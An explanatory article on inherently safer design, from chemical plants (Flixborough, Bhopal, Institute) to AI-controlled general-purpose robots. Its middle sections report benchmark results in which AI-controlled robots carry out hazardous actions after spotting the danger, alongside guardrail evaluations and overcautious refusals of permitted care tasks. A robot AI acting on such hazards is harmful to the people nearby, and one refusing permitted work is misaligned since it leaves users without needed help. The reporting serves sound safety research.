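# Inherently safer design for general-purpose robots

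## Hazards, risks and the order in which engineers control them

Inherently safer design means removing or reducing a hazard by changing the product or process itself, so that alarms, guards and rules deal only with the danger that remains. Chemical engineers developed the approach in the 1970s, and machinery designers have their own version. The idea now matters to robotics because companies are building robots for almost any household or factory job, and a machine strong and dexterous enough for that work can injure someone with the same movements it uses to do the job.

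Engineers cannot always eliminate a hazard. Petrol is useful as a fuel because it ignites easily and releases a lot of energy, and it is dangerous for the same reason. A refinery cannot remove the flammability and still have petrol to sell. A hazard that comes from the very property that makes a thing useful is an inseparable hazard. Engineers can still reduce the risk by keeping less petrol in the plant at one time, running shorter pipes and choosing pumps that seldom leak. Much of the argument about safe robots is about how many of a robot's hazards are inseparable, and how many exist only because nobody questioned the design.

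### Hazard and risk

A hazard is a property of a thing or situation that can cause harm, such as mass in motion, heat, a sharp edge or the toxicity of chlorine. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm from a hazard, given the people exposed to it and the protection they have. Engineers distinguish the two because a measure can lower the risk without changing the hazard.

A robot arm swinging a twenty-kilogram load presents the same hazard in a locked cage as it does in a kitchen, but the risk is much greater in the kitchen. The cage reduces the risk by keeping people away from the load, so propping the door open exposes them to the full hazard again. Cutting the load to one kilogram reduces the hazard itself, and that reduction remains even if the door is open. The risk left after all the protective measures are in place is called the residual risk.

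A design is inherently safer only with respect to a particular hazard, and a change that reduces one hazard may increase another. For example, a heavy base helps keep a robot from toppling onto a child, but it does more damage if it rolls over the child's foot.

### Flixborough and the four strategies

On 1 June 1974 a temporary pipe gave way at a chemical works near the English village of Flixborough. A cloud of hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid used in making nylon, escaped and exploded, killing 28 people. Nobody had properly designed the pipe, but Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the chemical company ICI, was more interested in the quantity of cyclohexane. Only a small part of it reacted on each pass through the reactors, so the works had to keep a large amount circulating, hot and under pressure. With less cyclohexane in the plant, the same pipe failure would have caused a smaller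 explosion. Kletz made the general argument in a 1977 lecture, published the following year as "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak".

He asked only that designers make a low inventory (the stock of material inside the equipment) one of their aims. Until then, he thought, they had mostly accepted whatever quantity the design required. He did not want to ban plants with large inventories, and he expected that alternatives would take time and often prove impossible.

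Kletz later described several routes to a safer plant. Mansfield and Cassidy's *Inherently Safer Approaches to Plant Design*, an early-1990s paper on a project the British safety regulator sponsored, lists them under his original names of intensification, substitution, attenuation and simplification. Engineers now usually say minimise, substitute, moderate and simplify.

Minimising means having less of the hazardous thing. A chemical company can make its product in small batches instead of one large vat, and a robot designer can move the motors from the arm to the base so that less mass swings about. Substituting means using something less hazardous for the same purpose, such as water-based paint instead of solvent-based paint, or soft rubber fingers instead of steel ones. Moderating means keeping the hazardous thing but using it under milder conditions. A plant can hold a dangerous chemical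 at low pressure or dissolve it in a safe solvent, and a robot can move slowly. Simplifying means removing parts and steps that can go wrong. A plant with fewer valves has fewer places to leak and fewer settings for an operator to get wrong, and a robot on a broad wheeled base stays upright even with the power off, without the balancing software that a legged robot needs.

Mansfield and Cassidy also describe a step before any of these, in which the company asks whether customers need the hazardous product at all. One of their examples is selling an insect repellent instead of an insect killer. The same question applies to robots. A household that wants chopped onions may not need a robot that handles knives if a food processor with an enclosed blade can do the cutting.

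### Three ways of ranking protective measures

Process engineers sort safety measures into four classes: inherent, passive, active and procedural. All four can be used against a runaway reaction, in which a chemical reaction gives off heat faster than the cooling system removes it and the heat speeds the reaction up further. An inherent measure changes the hazard, for instance by running the reaction in a solution so dilute that it cannot get dangerously hot. A passive measure, such as a blast wall, protects people without any device having to act. An active measure depends on a device acting, such as a sensor that detects the rising temperature and opens a valve to flood the reactor with coolant. The sensor, the wiring and the valve all have to work. A procedural measure depends on what people do, such as an operator watching a gauge and following a written instruction.

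For a swinging robot arm, the corresponding measures might be a lighter arm, foam padding, a protective stop (an automatic halt that a safety function triggers) and a rule against entering the room while the robot is working.

Engineers prefer the inherent measure because it is more reliable. Mansfield and Cassidy write that a plant's safety depends on its staff, its management, its engineered safety systems and the danger of the process itself. A company can make up for weakness in one with strength in another, so even a very hazardous plant can be tolerably safe if the company pays for good safety systems and good people. But added systems and management controls "can and do fail", and a plant with a smaller hazard depends on them less.

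Mansfield and Cassidy cite an estimate that up to 80% of a process plant's cost can be fixed by the time the conceptual flowsheet exists. Engineers who begin their safety work after that point can do little except add protections. For a robot, the equivalent point is probably when the manufacturer chooses the mass of the arms, the power of the motors, and whether to use legs or wheels. It makes these choices long before it knows which jobs its customers will ask for.

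The boundaries between the classes are not always clear. Chemical engineers disagree about whether a vessel strong enough to contain a runaway reaction is an inherent or a passive measure, though the answer matters little as long as the vessel holds. In robotics, the boundary between inherent and active measures needs more care. A speed limit is inherent if the robot's motors and gears cannot drive its arm faster than a quarter of a metre per second. If software limits a much faster motor to that speed, the robot behaves the same in normal operation, but the limit is active because the software has to work every time.

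Employers and workplace safety agencies use a different list, the hierarchy of controls. It runs from elimination through substitution, engineering controls and administrative controls to personal protective equipment such as gloves and helmets. An employer can eliminate the hazard of working at height, for example, by moving the work to the ground. Elimination isn't possible when the job is to deal with the hazard itself, as when a crew strips asbestos from a building. Measures lower on the list generally depend more on people remembering to do something. Most agencies present the order as a preference for the most reliable feasible measure, not as a rigid rule, and critics have drawn some good objections to applying it mechanically from experience in chemical plants.

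Makers of machinery, including robots, work from ISO 12100, the international standard on the general principles of machine safety. Under the standard, the designer defines the limits of the machine, assesses its risks and then reduces them in three steps. The first step is inherently safe design. The second is safeguarding with guards and protective devices, along with complementary measures such as an emergency stop. The third is information for use, which includes warnings, markings and manuals that explain the residual risk to the user. A manufacturer may not use a warning in place of a guard it could have fitted.

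| What the measure does | Process-safety class | Hierarchy of controls | ISO 12100 step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes or shrinks the hazard | Inherent | Elimination or substitution, with no clear place for "less" or "slower" | Inherently safe design |
| Protects without acting, like a fence | Passive | Engineering control | Safeguarding |
| Detects something and acts, like a protective stop | Active | Engineering control | Mostly safeguarding |
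| Tells people how to behave | Procedural | Administrative control | Information for use |
| Relies on people wearing gloves or a helmet | Procedural | Personal protective equipment | Information for use, since the maker can only advise it |

The three schemes agree best at the top and the bottom. In between, the hierarchy of controls is rather coarse. Building a robot to run at half speed is clearly an inherently safer design, but it counts as neither elimination nor substitution, because the robot still has a moving mass and the designer hasn't replaced that hazard with another. The hierarchy also puts a fence on the same level as a light curtain, an optical sensor that stops a machine when someone breaks the beam. Unlike the fence, the light curtain protects people only if it works at the moment someone walks through it.

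ISO 12100 also differs in that its first step is broader than the inherent class. It covers any change to a machine's design or operation that reduces risk without a guard or protective device. This includes parts of the control system and the placement of maintenance points outside the danger zone. Moving a greasing point keeps the technician away from the arm but leaves the arm as heavy and fast as before. A manufacturer can therefore correctly call a measure inherently safe design under the standard when a chemical engineer would say the hazard is undiminished. The chemical engineer's narrower meaning is more useful for comparing robot designs.

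The schemes are also meant for different users. Process safety developed in companies that both design and run their plants, the hierarchy of controls is mainly for employers, and ISO 12100 is for manufacturers. A private home has no employer to train the residents or provide helmets, and children will not have read the robot's manual. Factories rely a good deal on procedural measures, but these can reduce risk very little in a home, so the upper rows of the table matter more for a household robot than for an industrial one.

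### General-purpose robots in late 2026

A general-purpose robot takes open-ended instructions and performs many kinds of physical task in places nobody specifically programmed it for. An ordinary industrial robot repeats a movement that an engineer set up in advance. Many general-purpose robots run on a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written or spoken instruction into robot movements. Some now run on general language models, which control the robot by writing code. General-purpose robots are often humanoid, but they don't have to be.

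Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that general-purpose robots create hazards well beyond the collisions and excessive forces that robot engineers have traditionally studied. For example, a robot might mix bleach with ammonia while cleaning a kitchen, leave a blanket on a space heater or hand an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. It could do any of these while moving gently. They also argue that hardware limits how safe software can make a robot, and that soft materials and mechanically safe designs limit the damage when control fails, which they expect to happen sometimes.

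How capable the robots are depends heavily on the task. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a November test in which language models controlled a simulated humanoid through ten household and light industrial tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. It succeeded in every attempt to fit a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but no model got a single item of laundry into the washing machine and finished the job. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that on real robots, the leading language model completes about one in ten of the hardest tasks in one benchmark, at roughly 30 minutes and $115 for each success. Playground, which sells robot evaluations and so has an interest in the subject, also reports that by its index, the best system's odds of outscoring a fixed 2024 rival had doubled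 about every five weeks since September. If that pace held for a year, the leader would finish about nine in ten of the benchmark's hardest tasks. At the slower pace of the past two years, it would finish about a quarter.

Few of these robots are doing paid work yet. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, put 2025 sales of humanoids for industrial and professional use at about 7,000, and many of the buyers were research institutions or companies gathering training data (Reuters, *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year*, 2026). Factories installed more than 600,000 conventional industrial robots in the same year (IFR, *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application*, 2026). Wiley Industry News' *The market for humanoid robots is growing rapidly* (2026) gives a higher figure for humanoids, with over 20,000 produced and about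 a tenth of them in real-world use. Part of the gap is probably because the IFR counts only machines taller than 140 centimetres, and some of the best-selling models are shorter. Bank of America analysts cited by Reuters expect shipments of 90,000 in 2026. Most of the robots that will work in homes do not exist yet, so their makers can still change the design of their bodies.

### Comparing what a task needs with what injures

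None of the three schemes gives a designer a quick way to tell whether a particular hazard is inseparable. A simple comparison helps, but it does not appear in this form in Kletz's work or ISO 12100, and it is best treated as an aid to analysis, not an engineering rule.

For each hazardous property of a robot, such as speed, force, temperature or sharpness, designers can compare the level the task needs with the level at which injury begins. If the task needs a lower level, they can choose a limit between the two and build a robot that cannot exceed it. The robot can then do the job, and that property cannot hurt anyone, whatever instruction the robot receives and however badly it misjudges the situation. If the task needs a level equal to or above the one at which injury begins, any limit low enough to prevent injury also prevents the work, so safety has to come from separation, sensors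 and rules.

Limiting the temperature of a robot's water supply can remove the scalding hazard from some tasks but not others. Water at about 45 °C cleans dishes and is comfortable for an adult to touch, so a robot whose only hot water supply stops at that temperature can wash up and cannot scald an adult beside it. Tea needs water close to boiling, and water at 60 °C already burns adult skin within seconds, so no temperature limit can prevent scalds and still let the robot make tea.

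The level that causes injury depends on the part of the body, the length of contact and the person. A baby's skin burns faster than an adult's, so the margin at the sink is thinner in a house with a baby. The level that the work needs depends on the task. A general-purpose robot needs the highest level that any of its tasks requires, and if it works among the public it also has to avoid injuring the most fragile person it might meet. A protective limit therefore exists only if the largest *n* across all the tasks is below the smallest *i* across all the people. Adding tasks or kinds of people can narrow the gap between these two numbers but never widen it. Generality can therefore make a robot less safe even if its software never makes a mistake. For example, a hazard that is separable in a dishwashing robot may be inseparable in a robot that also makes tea.

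The comparison works only for properties that can be limited by degree, such as speed and force. Limits on speed or strength would not stop a robot from pouring bleach and ammonia into the same bucket, because it can do so slowly and with very little force. Keeping one of the two chemicals out of the house would prevent the robot from mixing them.

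## Why screening instructions does not remove the hazard

An instruction filter can also stop a robot from mixing bleach and ammonia, by blocking requests that appear harmful. Chatbot companies already use such filters, and adding one to a robot requires no change to its body. In process-safety terms, though, a filter is an active measure, which lowers the risk only when it works. If it fails, the robot's arm is as strong and fast as it would be without the filter.

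### From instruction to movement

A vision-language-action model works in a loop. The network receives a picture from the robot's cameras along with the instruction, and outputs a few numbers. The models that Chen, Gao and colleagues tested in *HazardArena* (2026) output seven: three for the gripper's next position, three for its orientation, and one for whether it should be open or closed. An ordinary controller turns these numbers into motor movements, and the loop repeats with a new picture.

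The network learns by imitating demonstrated movements, and nothing in the usual training teaches it to refuse some instructions. It also outputs only movements, so any refusal has to be a movement, such as returning the arm to its resting position. A general language model that controls a robot can decline in plain language at any point, whether it calls functions such as pick, place and pour, writes code, or chooses the gripper positions itself.

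Developers can put a text guard, which reads only the user's request, in front of the model. They can also use a planner above the model, which breaks "clean the kitchen" into steps and can decline one of them, or have a separate judge review the plan alongside a camera image. Finally, a filter between the model and the motors can inspect each movement command. It can keep the arm out of a region or below a certain speed, and such limits can run entirely outside the model. But movement commands are only coordinates, and Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that an arm can avoid every collision and still put a phone in water. A text guard, by contrast, receives the user's words but no information about what is on the table.

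### The same movement in different contexts

Barez notes in *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) that pouring from a kettle takes the same tilt and flow whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A chatbot can treat a request for a bomb recipe as harmful no matter who asks, but a robot can judge very few household requests this way.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) gives the example of a laboratory robot pouring a clear liquid into a waste beaker. This is routine unless the liquid is bleach and the beaker holds acid. The instruction can be identical in both cases, so a filter that reads only the instruction must either allow the dangerous case or block the routine one too. Better training cannot solve this, because the information needed to tell the cases apart is not in the text.

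A request can be dangerous because of a fact it does not mention, such as information on a label in front of the robot or something that happened earlier. One of Zhu and colleagues' test tasks asks a robot to hand someone a pan shortly after it has come off the heat. In another, a cat jumps into a laundry basket as the robot is lifting a dumbbell to put in it, so a request that was safe when the filter approved it becomes unsafe a few seconds later. A filter that judges requests one at a time also misses harm that comes only from a combination of harmless tasks.

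Chen and colleagues built HazardArena, which appeared in April 2026, to test whether vision-language-action models take context into account. They matched each unsafe task with safe twins that have the same setting and require the same skill. The instruction changes only as much as needed to name a different object or target. In one pair, the robot puts a power bank either on a tray or on a stove top. A robot's record on the safe twins helps show whether it refused an unsafe task or was too clumsy to complete it. A robot that doesn't get a fork into a power socket, for example, may have refused or may just have dropped the fork.

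The full collection has 51 tasks in seven categories, including fire, chemicals and privacy. The main experiments used ten pairs of safe and unsafe tasks and four models (OpenVLA-OFT, VLA-Adapter, NORA and π0), all trained only on demonstrations of the safe tasks. As the models improved at the safe tasks, they also improved at the unsafe ones. By the end of training, π0, the most capable of the four, completed 36% of the safe runs and 33% of the unsafe runs. Chen and colleagues also recorded how often the arm reached the point of imminent harm, such as holding a vessel of flammable liquid over a hot surface. π0 got that far in 61% of the unsafe runs, so many of its failures were due to poor execution rather than refusal.

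The results were similar on a physical arm, with a soft dummy in place of a baby and the power strip unplugged. π0 completed 46.0% of the safe runs and 39.6% of the unsafe ones. When the task was to hand something to the dummy, it succeeded 89% of the time with safe objects and 82% with unsafe ones.

Training a model only on safe demonstrations does not teach it caution, so Chen and colleagues added an equal number of examples in which the arm receives an unsafe instruction, approaches the object and then returns to its resting position. On the physical robot, unsafe completions fell from 39.6% to 0.4%, while safe completions stayed about the same at 47.4%. However, the refusal examples came from the same scenario templates as the test, so it is unclear how the robot would respond to a hazard the templates did not include. In simulation, the remaining failures were mostly on pairs that look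 alike, such as handing a baby one object instead of another.

General language models have much more knowledge of chemicals and kitchens, but they don't always use it when controlling a robot. Alt gave six models eleven tasks in which the instruction was harmless and the hazard was only in the scene. The models chose the hazardous action in 14% of cases when asked in chat about an imagined robot and in 47% when controlling a simulated arm, counting cases where a model first refused and later complied. Three open-weight models (models anyone can download) accounted for the whole increase, and the closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic showed no measurable change. In 73% of the unsafe episodes across all settings, the model had identified the hazard before going ahead.

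Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026), in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, found a large drop in refusals by closed models too. Seven leading models refused 73% of hazardous requests in text but 18–25% when they controlled a simulated robot. Six of them also controlled a real arm by commanding the gripper's position, and they refused 18% of 612 trials. One task was to put a can of compressed air on a burner. In the 174 runs where a model complied, no model mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability, although the same models bring up these dangers when asked in text. The two studies used different tasks, which may explain why they disagree about closed models. Most of Sun and colleagues' hazards required the model to work out what would happen to an object, while several of Alt's were written on a label or in a laboratory record.

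### False alarms and rare harms

A filter's recall is the share of harmful requests it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it flags. Making a filter stricter generally raises both.

Chen and colleagues also tested a judge, a vision-language model that received the instruction and a camera image and could freeze the arm. On average, it caught 77% of the unsafe tasks and flagged 10% of the safe ones. It caught every fire hazard but also stopped a third of the matching safe tasks, and it caught none of the cases in which the robot threw away valuables. In a separate comparison, the judge caught 92% of unsafe tasks and flagged 25% of safe ones when given only text. Adding the image lowered these rates to 83% and 14%, so the image helped mainly by letting more safe tasks through. Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, found that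 most text-only guards had to flag about 10% of harmless robot requests to miss fewer than half of the requests with implied harm.

Whether flagging 10% of harmless requests is tolerable depends on how rare harmful requests are. Tests like these contain roughly equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests. With 100 of each, a filter that catches half of the harmful requests and flags 10% of the harmless ones raises 60 flags, of which 50 are correct.

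In a home, nearly all requests are harmless. Suppose a robot receives 10,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, and its filter catches half of the harmful requests but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. The filter flags 5 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones, so only 5 of its 1,004 flags are correct, and the other 5 harmful requests still get through.

If a share *p* of requests are harmful, and a filter has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, the share of flagged requests that are harmful is *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is very small, *f* matters much more than *r*. The table shows the results of different filters on the same 10,000 requests. The second row uses the average rates of Chen and colleagues' judge.

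| Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 999 | 0.5% |
| 77% | 10% | 7.7 | 999 | 0.8% |
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |

The rate of one harmful request in a thousand is only an illustration, and the true rate will differ between homes and workplaces. At that rate, the filter in the first row could flag no more than about one harmless request in 2,000 if half of its flags were to be right. With a 10% false-positive rate, a household that makes 30 requests a day would get about three wrongful refusals daily. The robot could ask for confirmation instead of refusing, but the residents would probably get used to confirming and might then confirm the rare request that the filter had flagged correctly.

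*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026) tested 72 language models as controllers of a simulated robot in a patient's room, using 270 harmful instructions and a harmless rewrite of each. The models only produced plans, which another language model judged. On average, the models violated medical ethics in response to 54.4% of the harmful instructions. They were worst at refusing instructions that resembled ordinary clinical work, such as changing the settings on a medical device. Wrongly refusing an instruction can also do harm when a robot's job is to look after patients.

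The models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions on average, and 44 of the 72 refused fewer than 10%. Across all the models, Nakao and Takemoto found no significant correlation between violations and refusals of harmless instructions. Some models did well on both, so better training can reduce both kinds of error at once. Within the Claude and Gemini ranges, however, the safer models refused harmless instructions more often, with rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.82 across seven models each. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%. Both models are now old, and their successors may be better balanced.

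These figures probably understate the problem, because the harmless instructions were unusually easy to recognise as harmless. Nakao and Takemoto had each one rewritten to comply with all nine of the American Medical Association's ethical principles, and a hurried nurse's requests will often be more ambiguous. They also tried reminding the 17 least safe models, in their prompts, to behave responsibly, but violations fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. One small medical model went from refusing 7% of harmless instructions to refusing 96%, which made it useless as an attendant.

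### What context-aware guardrails add

Many roboticists would argue that these results justify better guardrails. In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues call for layered protection that takes the robot's surroundings into account. According to Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), they propose written rules for the AI, checks at several stages between instruction and movement, and training data that includes information about safety. Barez, one of the co-authors, also wants protection that doesn't depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter.

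LEASH, which Zhu and colleagues published in November 2026, implements the layered approach for robots controlled by a general language model. Each of its three gates sends camera images to a fast decision model, which returns a safety score. The task gate checks the instruction before the robot starts and can end the task. The action gate checks each movement or skill that the controlling model proposes. The commit gate pauses the robot just before it opens its gripper or pours something, since these steps are often hard to undo. If the action or commit gate rejects a step, the controlling model has to find another way or abandon the task. The gates and the controlling model all use the same safety policy of 13 rules.

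Zhu and colleagues tested LEASH on their own benchmark, RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. They count a run as harmful if it causes harm or probably would have without intervention, so carrying a cup of milk over a power strip counts even if nothing spills. A run is a safe success if the robot completes a safe task or stops an unsafe one. The table gives their results from 276 simulated runs for each model with and without LEASH.

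| Controlling model | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH | Safe successes without LEASH | Safe successes with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 79.0% | 80.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 72.1% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 75.0% | 79.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 23.2% | 51.1% |

LEASH added less than 2% to the average time for the two models that Zhu and colleagues timed, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer with a robot of this kind would have little reason not to use something similar. LEASH also avoids much of the false-alarm problem, because a false alarm at the second or third gate makes the robot take a detour instead of abandoning the whole task.

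The evidence is thinner for physical robots. Each of five models attempted the 13 physical tasks once with LEASH. Four of them caused no harm, but 13 runs without harm are still compatible with a true harm rate of about 20%. The fifth, Grok 4.7, caused harm in 5 of its 13 runs, down from 10 without LEASH. The safety policy also matches the benchmark closely. One of its rules forbids carrying open drinks over things that liquid would damage, and RoboRisk has a family of tasks about that. The results are therefore weaker evidence about hazards that the rules leave out, and Sinha and colleagues think it is infeasible to list all the hazards of this kind.

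Much of the safety also came from the controlling model rather than the gates. The task gate, the closest of the three to an instruction filter, stopped only about half of the unsafe goals in simulation. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, guided by the policy, refused the rest themselves. GPT-6 Luna proposed more unsafe actions, and the action gate let at least 25 of them through.

Some of the useful work left undone is close to people. On the physical robot, none of the four better models completed either the task of moving a cleaver around a dummy's hand or that of placing a knife beside one, with or without LEASH, and they usually didn't start. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the dummy's arm with a phone or a power strip, the same models began at once. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol would not put even a permitted first dose of medicine into a drink. This caution prevents injuries,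 but a care robot that behaved this way could not do much of its job.

Adding more checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Two independent filters that each catch half of the harmful requests would together catch three quarters of them. If each also flags 10% of harmless requests, the pair would flag 19%. LEASH's gates are not independent of each other or of the controlling model, because they all use the same camera images and the same policy. If the images don't show a hazard and the policy doesn't mention it, every layer may miss it.

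Context-aware guardrails can make harmful movements much rarer. Limits on speed and force don't help with hazards such as mixing chemicals, so guardrails may be the best protection against them for a household that keeps both chemicals. But guardrails don't reduce the robot's mass, speed or strength. If all three gates wrongly approve a path that swings a cast-iron pan into someone's head, the pan hits as hard as it would have without them.

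## What designing hazards out has achieved and cost in chemical plants

A lighter pan or a slower arm would limit the injury even if all three gates failed. Chemical engineers have been making changes of that kind for almost fifty years. These changes have made some hazards much smaller, but they have also introduced new hazards and shifted others onto different people. Nobody has yet shown that laws requiring firms to consider such designs reduce accidents.

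### Hazards that chemical plants have reduced

Many of the gains came from keeping less of a dangerous chemical on site. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, describes a European company that used phosgene, a highly toxic gas, to make other chemicals. It stored many tons of phosgene between the unit that made the gas and the unit that used it, until it developed a process that could start up quickly and make phosgene on demand. Another plant replaced the stirred tank for a chlorination reaction with a reactor that mixed the chemicals better. The new reactor was a third of the size, finished each batch in a quarter of the time and used half as much chlorine, so it was probably also cheaper to run.

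Milder storage conditions can also greatly reduce how far a dangerous cloud travels after a leak. Switching from pure ammonia to a 28% solution in water cuts that distance by a factor of up to ten. *Inherently Safer Design* (Hendershot, 2008), a set of slides for a New Jersey workshop, gives calculated distances for monomethylamine, a toxic gas that plants store as a liquid. A leak could carry a life-threatening concentration 1.9 km downwind from a tank at 10 °C, but 0.6 km from one at −6 °C. The shorter distance depends on working refrigeration, so cold storage is partly an active measure.

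These changes limit the size of the worst possible release, even if every safeguard fails. The National Research Council's *The Use and Storage of Methyl Isocyanate (MIC) at Bayer CropScience* (2012) adds that a smaller danger zone usually contains fewer schools, hospitals and nursing homes, which are hard to evacuate.

### Safer with respect to which hazard?

Early refrigerators used ammonia, which is toxic and flammable; sulphur dioxide, which is toxic and corrosive; or flammable hydrocarbons. In the 1930s manufacturers began replacing these with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which do not burn and have low toxicity. For safety in the home, this substitution was close to ideal. But CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. Chemists only worked this out in 1974, so even the most careful safety review in the 1930s would almost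 certainly have missed it.

Manufacturers have since gone back to a flammable refrigerant in many home refrigerators, but they use very little of it. Hendershot mentions designs that need as little as 120 grams of isobutane, roughly half of what a standard camping-gas cartridge holds. Engineers had earlier replaced flammable refrigerants with a chemical whose hazard nobody knew about. Where both minimising and substituting are possible, one reason to prefer minimising may be that people already understand the hazard that remains.

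Some side effects are easier to foresee. Carbon dioxide can replace a flammable, toxic solvent, but it dissolves things well only at more than 70 times atmospheric pressure. Water-based paint removes the fire hazard of solvent-based paint, but microorganisms can grow in it, so manufacturers add a biocide.

Added protections can create hazards too. Early car air bags sometimes killed children and small adults in collisions that would not otherwise have seriously injured them. Manufacturers later made the bags inflate less forcefully, a change that Hendershot counts as a possible example of inherently safer design.

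### Moving the risk to someone else

Suppose a plant replaces a 50,000-gallon storage tank with a 5,000-gallon one. The largest possible spill falls by a factor of ten, but the plant still uses as much of the chemical each year. Hendershot, in *A New Spin on Safety*, notes that the plant will probably have to replace large rail deliveries with smaller, more frequent ones by truck. A rail car holds about ten times as much as a truck, according to the National Research Council, so the number of journeys rises sharply. A spill on the road may also be harder to deal with, because a public emergency crew may face any of hundreds of chemicals, while plant staff usually handle a few they know well.

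Diluting a chemical has a similar drawback. Delivering one ton of ammonia as a 28% solution means moving about 3.6 tons of liquid. Each truck is less dangerous, but there are more of them. Daniel Crowl, a chemical engineer interviewed in Safety+Health's *Inherently Safer Design*, describes this as a general problem with safer substitutes that a plant needs in larger amounts.

People affected by a plant sometimes disagree about which design is safer, and both sides are right because the safer design is different for each group. Hendershot's example is a plant that can buy chlorine in one-ton cylinders or in a 90-ton rail car. Residents of a town a couple of miles away would prefer the cylinders, because the gas from one cylinder is unlikely to reach them. The operators would prefer the rail car, because even a small leak could injure them and they would connect and disconnect one container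 instead of 90.

If every container has the same small chance *p* of losing all its chlorine, the expected loss is 90*p* tons for either the rail car or the 90 cylinders. But the cylinders replace a rare, large release with more frequent small ones. This benefits the town and harms the operators, which helps to explain the disagreement.

Shrinking a reactor can make an accident smaller but more likely. A small reactor may have to run hotter or at higher pressure to make as much product as a large one, and conditions inside it change faster after a fault. Hendershot compares a 20-cubic-metre tank with a half-cubic-metre continuous reactor for nitration, a reaction with nitric acid that gives off a lot of heat. In the small reactor, the mixture can become explosive in about three minutes if the organic ingredient stops flowing while the acid continues. The small reactor holds a fortieth as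 much material as the tank but depends more heavily on its sensors and valves.

Engineers can often settle a choice like the nitration by calculation, since the possible accidents are fires and explosions either way, but the chlorine dispute also requires someone to decide how to weigh the operators' safety against the town's.

Some designs avoid transferring risk. One company built its new plant next to the factory that made its ethylene oxide, a toxic and explosive gas, and received it by pipeline, which removed the storage tank and the deliveries. A British waterworks installed equipment that makes chlorine from salt water on demand. Risk transfer is therefore a good reason to examine the whole supply chain, but not a general argument against reducing stocks.

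### When the more hazardous option carries less risk

*IST Trade-Offs* (2010), a paper for a conference of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, raises the more basic objection that a more hazardous option with good enough safeguards can be at least as safe as an inherently safer technology (IST). It adds that the hazardous option's benefits may justify the extra expense and supervision. One of its examples is that flying kills far fewer people per kilometre than driving, even though an airliner carries tons of fuel about ten kilometres up and cannot pull over if something goes wrong. Flying is safer largely because airlines and regulators spend so much on maintenance, training and accident investigation.

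Hendershot accepts that the inherently safer option is not always safer overall. He writes that inherent measures are "usually (but not always)" the most reliable, and that most plants also need the other three classes of measure.

Those protections may have to work extremely well to make up for a larger hazard. Suppose dangerous faults are equally common at two plants, but an uncontrolled accident would kill 1,000 people at one and 10 at the other. The first plant's safeguards must fail one-hundredth as often for expected deaths to be equal. They also have to stay that reliable for decades, including years when the company is short of money. An inspector can check the size of a tank much more easily than verify that a safety system will fail only once in 10,000 emergencies.

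The disaster at Bhopal, India, in 1984 shows how safeguards can deteriorate. More than 40 tons of methyl isocyanate, a volatile and very toxic liquid, escaped from a pesticide plant and killed thousands of people. The plant had a refrigeration system to keep the chemical cold and a flare to burn escaping gas. Managers had shut down the refrigeration months earlier, and the flare was out of service for repairs.

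Many oil refineries use hydrogen fluoride as a catalyst in alkylation, a process that makes a high-octane ingredient of petrol. The US Environmental Protection Agency's proposed rule *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) describes the chemical as lethal at 30 parts per million. Other refineries use sulphuric acid or newer catalysts instead, but modifying or replacing an existing hydrogen fluoride unit costs between $50 million and $900 million.

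EPA reports that six of the 43 refineries with these units accounted for 89% of the group's accident costs between 2014 and 2023, and tentatively concludes that most of the refineries manage the risk well. That may be true of ordinary accidents, but ten years of data cannot establish much about rare disasters. A group of plants that has no catastrophe in a decade could still average as many as about three per decade over the long run.

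### Methyl isocyanate in West Virginia

According to the National Research Council, a pesticide plant at Institute, West Virginia, had made and stored methyl isocyanate (MIC) since 1966. MIC is the chemical that escaped at Bhopal. In August 2008, when Bayer CropScience owned the plant, a pressure vessel exploded and killed two workers. Debris hit the steel shield around a tank some 70 feet away containing about 6.8 tons of MIC. The shield held, but the US Chemical Safety Board found that if the vessel had flown towards the tank, it might have torn open a vent pipe and released MIC vapour.

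A year later Bayer announced that it would cut MIC storage by 80%, the National Research Council reports. The company could remove the above-ground tank because it stopped making some of the pesticides that needed it. Congress then paid for a study of the alternatives, and a National Research Council committee reviewed four types of option that Bayer had considered.

| Option | Main advantage | Main drawback |
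|---|---|---|
| Keep the existing process | Much less wastewater than some alternatives | A large stock of MIC close to a community |
| Make the pesticides without MIC | No risk of exposure to MIC | Some methods give a less pure product |
| Make MIC and use it immediately | No stored MIC that could escape | Major redesign and a less pure product |
| Rearrange the equipment | Less MIC in storage and less movement around the site | Some stored MIC remains |

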